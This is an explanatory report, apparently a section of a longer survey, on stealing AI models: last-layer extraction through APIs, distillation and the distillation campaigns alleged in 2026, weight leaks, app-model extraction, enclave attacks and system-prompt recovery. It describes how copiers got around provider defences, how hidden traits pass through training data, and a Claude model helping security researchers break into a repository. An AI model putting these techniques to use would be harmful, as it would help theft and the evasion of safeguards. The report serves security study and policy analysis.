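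The other team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, did publish an estimate for one version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their 2024 paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers would make the width look larger. They then inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time, like other models of that width. This inference is plausible but weak, because it assumes that the guess of 4,096 is right and that OpenAI chose ordinary proportions for the model.

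### How much of a model this is

The last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage are the largest part of a production language model that anyone is publicly known to have recovered through an API. Ada's last layer is probably the larger share of its model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed ada's parameter count, but the model in its published GPT-3 family with the same width, 1,024, has about 350 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If ada is that model, its last layer has about 1,024 × 50,000 = 51 million weights, or roughly 15% of the total.

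The share would be much smaller for a larger model. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its last layer therefore has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the 70 billion. A rival with only this layer couldn't run the model, since all the earlier layers would be missing. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer, although the width gives a rough idea of a model's size.

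Attackers can also remove about half of the remaining uncertainty about the last layer, but this costs far more. Most language models rescale the final list of numbers to a fixed length before the last layer, so every possible list lies on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and finding the ellipsoid's exact shape narrows down the layer's possible parameters. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that the API answers needed to find this shape would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, they would cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo prices. Calculating the shape from those answers would then take thousands of years with the method tested in the paper.

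Nobody seems to have extracted any layer beyond the last. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do it, and Khilar wrote in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (June 2026) that the attack still hadn't been extended. *JudgeStealer* (August 2026) also gives the last layer as its example of a recovered component.

Khilar argues that the obstacle is a lack of information in the answers, so better algorithms wouldn't remove it. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one part of the layer below could change without affecting any answer. This limit helps a developer keep the exact weights secret, but it gives little protection against a working copy, which doesn't need them. Khilar leaves open whether it applies to realistic models, whose inputs vary much more than the toy model's.

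### How providers changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Unlike the owners of DVD encryption, the two companies could make these changes for every customer at once.

The simplest fix was to stop customers from adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same request. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack cost about a tenth as much when a request allowed both. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues estimated a larger difference for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, from $512 with probabilities to $16,384 without them. They also pointed out that if one person did the expensive part and published the result, anyone could then recover further sets of scores cheaply.

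Removing the score adjustment would be more effective, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way around that defense. But customers use the feature for legitimate purposes, such as preventing a model from using certain words. Providers could also add random noise to the scores. In Khilar's toy model, noise made the recovered layer less accurate but didn't hide the width, even at the highest noise level tested.

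A developer could also mislead attackers about a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, an open model with a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding dimensions filled with random numbers. The added dimensions were too weak to noticeably affect the answers. This resembles the useless code that obfuscators add to programs, except that an attacker using an API can't inspect the model's internals to look for the additions.

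According to Finlayson and colleagues' paper on signatures, by autumn 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still returned probabilities, and it did so for only a handful of models. APIs that do return them typically give only the top 5 or 20 (*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, 2026). The published attack therefore no longer works on most leading models, though the providers' changes don't affect any answers collected earlier.

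### How much an answer can reveal

These changes greatly reduced the information in each answer. Suppose the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights (1.6 trillion bits) has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The table shows the most an attacker could learn from each token the model produces, at 16 bits per number. The last row assumes the attacker already has the last layer.

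| What the API returns for each token | Maximum information | Tokens needed for 1.6 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | 17 bits | 94 billion |
| The 20 likeliest tokens and their probabilities | 660 bits | 2.4 billion |
| The scores of all 100,000 tokens | 131,072 bits | 12 million |

Together, the 100,000 scores carry no more information than the 8,192 numbers they are computed from. Even so, an API that returns only the token reveals at least 7,700 times less information than one that returns every score.

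The small networks were much easier targets by this measure. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about 30 answers per parameter, each a 64-bit number. At the same ratio, extracting the hypothetical language model would take about 3 trillion answers.

The figures in the table are minimums, and an attacker would need far more tokens in practice because ordinary text is predictable. But the cost of the answers may not be what protects a language model. If output costs $10 per million tokens, 94 billion tokens would cost $940,000. If each token revealed only one bit, the attacker would need 1.6 trillion tokens, which would cost $16 million. A large company could afford that, though the developer would probably notice a customer buying so much output.

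Working out a model's weights from its answers is harder. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks only 48 neurons wide would take on the order of 2¹²⁸ queries to copy exactly, because they respond to only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Trained language models are much more regular, but nobody has published a method, even an impractical one, for calculating all their weights. An attacker can instead train another model on the answers, which doesn't require calculating the weights.

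## Distillation in experiments and in reported campaigns

A rival that can't calculate a model's weights can train a new model on the original's answers. The original is called the teacher and the new model the student. In experiments, students have improved a lot on particular tasks after training on surprisingly few answers, but some abilities transfer much better than others. In 2026, US companies accused Chinese competitors of collecting many millions of answers for this purpose. The evidence that somebody collected the answers is much stronger than the evidence of how much they helped.

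### Learning from probabilities or from text

Three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to replace a cumbersome group of models with a single one. According to Quanta Magazine, they started from a weakness of ordinary training, which treats all wrong answers as equally bad. The original models' probabilities contain more information, and for a photograph of a dog they might show that "cat" is a better wrong answer than "car".

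The same applies to language models. Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "She poured the tea into a", and gives "cup" a probability of 70%, "mug" 20% and "glass" 10%. It then picks "cup". Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss, which depends on q, the student's own probability for each word:

```
text alone:          loss = −log q(cup)
with probabilities:  loss = −0.7 log q(cup) − 0.2 log q(mug) − 0.1 log q(glass)
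```

The first loss is lowest when the student gives "cup" a probability of 100%, and the second is lowest when its probabilities match the teacher's 70%, 20% and 10%. A student could also learn those proportions from text, but the teacher would have to continue the sentence many times.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that rivals can't use the original method on closed models because the APIs don't reveal enough of the models' probabilities, so they have to train on text. Developers can still use probabilities when they distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a common recipe in which a lab trains separate expert models in maths, coding and other fields, then combines them in one student model. The student generates the answers,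 and the experts score every token.

A closed model can also help a rival without writing any of the answers the student learns from. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists two such uses: removing errors from training data and grading the student's attempts at hard problems.

### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Generating the data cost less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. In the team's own blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times, so the team seemed to have copied a commercial model for less than $600.

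Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such comparisons were misleading. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and other skills, the models had hardly improved, except at tasks common in their training data. They had learned to imitate ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the raters mistook for accuracy.

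Imitation worked better on a narrow task. Training on ChatGPT's answers to one type of factual question raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on such questions from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Training on broad imitation data had lowered it to 15%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

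### Reasoning traces

Distillation results improved when teacher models began to write out their reasoning before answering. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, gives a student model many steps to learn from instead of just a final answer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. It trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. DeepSeek then used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with the smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition math problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

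| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but scored less than half as high as R1 on GPQA, which requires knowledge as well as method. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of that size. At that size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. However, DeepSeek owned the teacher and had all its reasoning, which a rival copying a closed model usually lacks.

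Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues needed far less data for s1, which they published weeks later. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems and the reasoning Google's Gemini produced for them, which customers could see at the time. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would have cost less than $50 to rent. The model solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8 before the training, although part of the gain came from making it generate longer reasoning.

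The choice of training problems mattered a great deal. When the 1,000 problems were chosen at random, the trained model solved only 11 test problems. Qwen2.5 had already been trained on a very large amount of mathematics, so the thousand examples probably taught it to use abilities it already had rather than giving it new ones.

### What a closed teacher adds

*The Distillation Game* (2026) isolates the value of a closed model's reasoning more directly. It trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on different kinds of data and tested the model on GSM8K (school maths problems) and the harder MATH.

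| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on the reasoning added about 50 percentage points on GSM8K, but only one to five on MATH. On GSM8K, the students may mainly have learned to write out their steps, since Meta reported a score of about 78% for its own instruction-tuned version of the same small model. The experiment shows that closed models' reasoning makes good training data, but not that it contains something a rival couldn't get elsewhere.

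A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. The type of teacher can matter more than its size. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion parameters to summarise articles. A teacher that reasoned raised their score by 18.7 points over the untrained model, while one of the same size that didn't reason raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.6. But on short articles, the reasoning teacher's students were less faithful to the text.

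Students can also improve their answers without reasoning any better. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation made a model more accurate on 1,273 medical exam questions but increased the errors in its written reasoning. The teacher's reasoning had fewer errors, so the student had not simply copied the teacher's mistakes. Gudibande and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023, when students' answers looked more competent than they were.

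Epoch AI guessed that distillation could let a company get close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less, and called its own evidence patchy. In one example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so if Epoch is right, distillation would reduce their disadvantage but not remove it.

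### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that don't appear in its training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers and removed any sequence that contained anything else. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the numbers. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

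This worked only when teacher and student had started from the same or closely related weights. A short calculation shows why shared origins matter. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d, its outputs change by about Jd. A student that still has the original weights then takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

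```
student's step       =  r × Jᵀ J d        (r is a small positive number)
overlap with d       =  r × |J d|²  ≥  0
```

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data is about. If the student had started from a different point than the teacher, its J would be different and the argument would fail.

A rival that trains its own base model is therefore unlikely to pick up a closed model's hidden traits in this way. The effect matters more to developers who distil their own models, and to anyone whose teacher and student models were built from the same open-weight model.

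### What defences cost

The most common defence is to hide the reasoning or show only a summary. In *The Distillation Game*, training on summaries still improved the student model, though less than training on full reasoning. A rival may also be able to fill in the missing steps. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a separate model to reconstruct plausible reasoning behind the visible answers of a closed model, GPT-5.6-Luna. A student trained on these reconstructions beat one trained on the answers alone by 8.93 points on GSM8K and 6.40 on MATH-500. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached an answer.

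Providers could instead show reasoning that is less useful as training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that even fairly capable students did worse after training on rewritten reasoning. Asking the teacher to write obscurely from the start hardly worked, leaving students within 3% of their normal accuracy. The provider therefore has to pay for a second, rewriting step on every protected answer. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests paraphrasing by a smaller, separate model, so the expensive model doesn't have to run twice.

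These tests may be too easy. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that researchers had tested defences only against a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back. De Sutter and colleagues found much the same weakness in obfuscation research.

Watermarks affect users less. The provider slightly biases the model's choice of words in a secret pattern that it can later detect. Google compared watermarked and ordinary text in nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the pattern, even if only 5% of its training text is watermarked. A watermark can help prove copying but doesn't prevent it, and Pan and colleagues (2025) found that copiers could remove the mark and keep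 what the student had learned.

Most providers also look for suspicious accounts. This is difficult because every known type of distillation request also has innocent uses, according to the industry's Frontier Model Forum. Providers have to look for patterns across many accounts, and the copier can make those patterns hard to detect. Anthropic describes a case in which a company sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests a day per account, no more than an ordinary customer might send.

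### The accusations of February 2026

Suspicions about distillation go back at least to 2024. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API that year. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and written code to collect answers for distillation. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, but didn't name who was responsible.

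The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly went through resellers, which replaced each banned account with another.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training a model. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

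Lambert estimated that 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. Even the low estimate exceeds the 94 billion tokens that could in theory determine 100 billion weights. A company can also train its own model on such data without calculating the original model's weights.

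### Larger numbers in June and September

In a letter to US senators in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of a bigger campaign, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher figures and named seven Chinese companies, but gave no counts for two of them, MiniMax and SenseTime.

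| Published | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | About 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
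| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The rise since February could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using a Chinese model, and kept some of those answers for training. If this is true, the companies were getting realistic questions as well as good answers. Lambert thinks questions are often harder to obtain than answers.

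The September account gives some idea of how well Anthropic's defences work. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. One company tried over 12,000 ways of obtaining Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and switched to an older Claude and another US company's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. One developer's improved defence can therefore shift the copying to a competitor.

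Anthropic has since made it harder for new customers to alter the conversation around Claude's reasoning, and it can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. Identity checks seem to make Riot Games' bans last longer in South Korea, so they could help Anthropic too. But a rival may not need accounts, since Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

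### Which claims outsiders can check

Almost all the numbers come from companies that compete with the accused. SCSP, a US think tank that favours a strong response, describes the counts it uses in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Numbers of exchanges and accounts | Anthropic's logs alone |
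| Which companies were responsible | Anthropic's analysis of its logs, with some support from other US firms |
| DeepSeek staff evaded OpenAI's restrictions | OpenAI's statement to Congress |
| Institutions linked to China's military trained on US models' answers | Their own papers and patent applications |
| How much the accused companies' models improved | Inference, with no published measurement |

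The fourth claim has the best public evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites a 2024 paper in which researchers generated eight OpenAI answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. But these documents cover the work of certain researchers and don't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba did on a much larger scale.

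The US government went further than the companies. In September, three agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which named six firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale and sophistication are good evidence that the firms valued the data, but they don't show how much the firms' models depended on it.

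Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either model came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until September 2025, after that period ended.

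The advisory also says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert had argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 came out too late to affect Kimi K3 much.

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory as groundless, arguing that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That is true, but it doesn't address the allegation of fraudulent accounts.

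The accused companies have given less detail in their replies. When *Nature* published their work on R1 in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that their base model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quoted a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

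Tests on the models themselves might eventually provide independent evidence of distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) develops one using student models whose teacher models are known. A model calling itself Claude is weaker evidence, because it could have learned to do so from text on the web.

### Contracts and sanctions

OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google also treated the reported campaigns as violations of their terms. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described such violations as breach of contract. Companies rarely enforced these terms before the recent campaigns. Lambert recalls that academics and open-model developers worried about the terms in 2022 and 2023, but that no smaller developer had faced any action.

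US law offers stronger penalties, but they may not apply. According to Just Security, courts haven't settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Computer-fraud law may fit better where companies used false credentials, but US prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to court. Just Security therefore recommends sanctions. It also discusses the charge that US developers are hypocritical to object, because they trained their own models on material from the web, often without permission.

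On 23 April 2026, in a memorandum called NSTM-4, the White House accused foreign entities based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. It promised to help US companies defend themselves and to hold the offenders accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, a bill to identify and punish those responsible.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with China. The administration did add Alibaba's Singapore unit to the list in November, but over restricted chips, not distillation. Alibaba denied that the unit had diverted any chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc,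 2026).

### How much of rivals' progress this explains

Lambert thinks distillation is useful but not crucial. It helps most when a company enters a new field and needs examples to get started. After that, the student model needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) likewise describes it as a good starting point for reasoning models but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

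Lambert's argument about volume was stronger in February than it is now. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have a noticeable effect on its next model, which seems right. But Anthropic later said DeepSeek had made 80 times as many in two weeks, and Alibaba's alleged 151 million would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens at Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange. His argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on these totals.

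CNAS takes the opposite view, arguing mainly that competent companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't have gone to such trouble for nothing. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts. This evidence makes it likely that distillation helps, but saving even a few months could have been reason enough for the companies to do it. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it has not published the experiments.

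Measuring directly how much distillation helped a Chinese model would require training the model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of distillation either. Chinese models do best at coding and science, which may be easier to distil, but developers may also have focused on those fields because they are profitable.

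A company that distils another company's model can add its own training to what it copies, so it doesn't necessarily stay behind. NSTM-4 stated that models from unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. Lambert gives an example from Anthropic, whose smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because of distillation from Opus.

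Cutting off access would be a better test. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that this would cause a temporary setback and hurt independent labs more than large companies with their own data. But in November, the US government and AI companies were tightening access to chips and models at the same time, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If Chinese developers slow down, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from losing Claude's answers and how much from losing chips.

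## Model weights and instructions that escaped by other routes

Someone who obtains a model's weights doesn't need to extract or distil it. In the best-known leaks of weights, the developer had already given copies to outsiders. As of early December 2026, no one has been publicly reported to have stolen the weights of a leading developer's hosted model. However, thieves have taken the weights of at least one smaller company's hosted model, and leading developers' source code and behaviour guidelines have leaked.

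### Copies shared with a few people

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it had approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Seven days later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Copies spread through BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to each other, so Meta could not stop them by shutting down one server. Its takedown notices worked no better than the film studios' campaign against DeCSS. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

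Mistral, a French developer, lost control of a model in a similar way. A 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu appeared on a model-sharing site around 28 January 2024. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mensch also said that Mistral had finished the main part of the training on the day it released another model, 27 September 2023. The customer therefore had the model for at most about four months before the leak.

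Mistral had watermarked this copy and rounded its weights to save memory, but neither change made the model much less useful. According to The Decoder, Miqu matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests and came second to GPT-4 on one benchmark.

These delays depended on the people who had copies, not on any technical protection. If 1,000 people have a copy, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

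### Intrusions and accidents at AI companies

NovelAI, a small US company, launched a hosted image generator on 3 October 2022. It said that intruders got into its code repositories three days later, and the model's weights were soon circulating online. NovelAI had built the model on Stable Diffusion, which was already open, so it lost much less than a leading developer would lose if a frontier model were stolen. But the theft shows that hosting a model doesn't protect its weights if the company's own systems are insecure.

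The incidents reported at leading developers in 2026 exposed material other than model weights. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), a packaging error revealed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Part of Claude Code runs on customers' computers, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers.

In April, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to only about 40 companies to help them improve their security before a wider release. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that a small group gained access on the day of the announcement, with help from someone at a contractor. Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access, according to Fortune (2026). A security executive told Fortune that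 thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access.

*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how three researchers from the security company Hacktron reached OpenAI's private code in June. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contained the company's "algorithmic secrets", but Deutscher does not report any access to model weights. The researchers started with a flaw in OpenAI's public user forum, for which a fix had existed for about a year. Claude Opus 4.8 helped them write an attack that worked on their own test system but not on OpenAI's. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which quickly got past the remaining defence. The researchers told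 OpenAI, which fixed the problem within 14 hours.

Employees can also take secrets with them. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the computer systems on which Google trains its AI models. Ding had begun copying files in May 2022, and Google didn't discover this until late 2023.

The absence of reported thefts of frontier weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. An intelligence agency would keep such a theft secret, whereas game crackers want people to know when they break a game's protection. Many national security experts told the US research organisation RAND (2024) that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

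The distillation campaigns are some indirect evidence that the accused Chinese companies didn't have the weights of the models they were querying, at least up to the summer of 2026. A company that had Claude's weights would have little reason to send millions of requests through fraudulent accounts. The campaigns are weaker evidence about governments, which might not share stolen weights with companies.

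### Models inside phone apps

When a developer puts a model in a phone app, every user receives a copy of the weights. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained models. Most of the models did small jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. The developers of 602 of these apps (41%) hadn't encrypted the models, so anyone could copy them from the app's files.

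The other 866 apps encrypted their models but, like packed programs, had to decrypt them in memory to run them. Sun and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple tool that ran an app and searched its memory for the decrypted model. It succeeded with 66% of the protected apps. Encrypting a model several times, as some vendors did, didn't help.

Many apps contained the same models, bought from a few suppliers. The tool recovered 18 different models, which appeared in 347 apps, or about 40% of the protected ones. The 66% presumably refers only to the apps that the researchers ran. Even using the 40% figure, someone with modest skills could have obtained models from 602 + 347 = 949 of the 1,468 apps, or 65%.

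This sharing makes each break more useful to attackers. For example, 81 of the apps used the same model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph. Anyone who extracted the model from one app could study how to fool all 81.

Ren and colleagues (2024) later had an even higher success rate with DeMistify, a tool that automatically finds a model in an app and reuses it. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular Google Play apps, or 83%. The studies' tools and samples differ too much to show that protection had worsened, but it clearly still wasn't good.

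Language models on users' devices have had the same problem. In 2024 Google put Gemini Nano, the smallest of its Gemini models, into test versions of its Chrome browser, and users posted copies of the weights online.

### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave is meant to let a developer run a model on someone else's machine without revealing the weights to the machine's owner. The processor encrypts everything the protected program keeps in memory, using a key that never leaves the chip.

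The developer first sends the encrypted weights. The chip then produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running in the enclave. The developer checks the signature and the program before sending the key to decrypt the weights. If an attacker can forge attestations, the developer may send the key to a machine that has no protection.

Sun and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that phone enclaves were impractical for many models, because 54% of the apps used the graphics chip, which an enclave couldn't easily reach. Nvidia has since added similar protection to its data-centre chips. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves were an important next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production.

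Academic researchers then broke several of the leading products:

| Attack | Published | Result | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | About $50 |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Theft of an Intel attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Forged attestations on newer Intel and AMD systems, which also undermined Nvidia's protection | Under $1,000 |
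| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control over protected programs on AMD servers | None, but the attacker must control the host machine |

The costs don't include the researchers' time and expertise. The first three attacks also require physical access to the server, so they are a bigger threat to a developer that installs its model in customers' offices than to one that runs it in its own guarded data centre.

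AMD could fix StackWarp with an update, but the three physical attacks exploit how the hardware encrypts memory, which is much harder to change in servers already sold. Intel and AMD replied that their products weren't designed to withstand such attacks. Microsoft designed the Xbox One to withstand attacks by its owner, which may help explain why its security lasted so much longer.

### Recovered instructions

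Developers often guide a hosted model with a system prompt, hidden text that the model receives before the user's message. The model has to process this text to follow it, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it.

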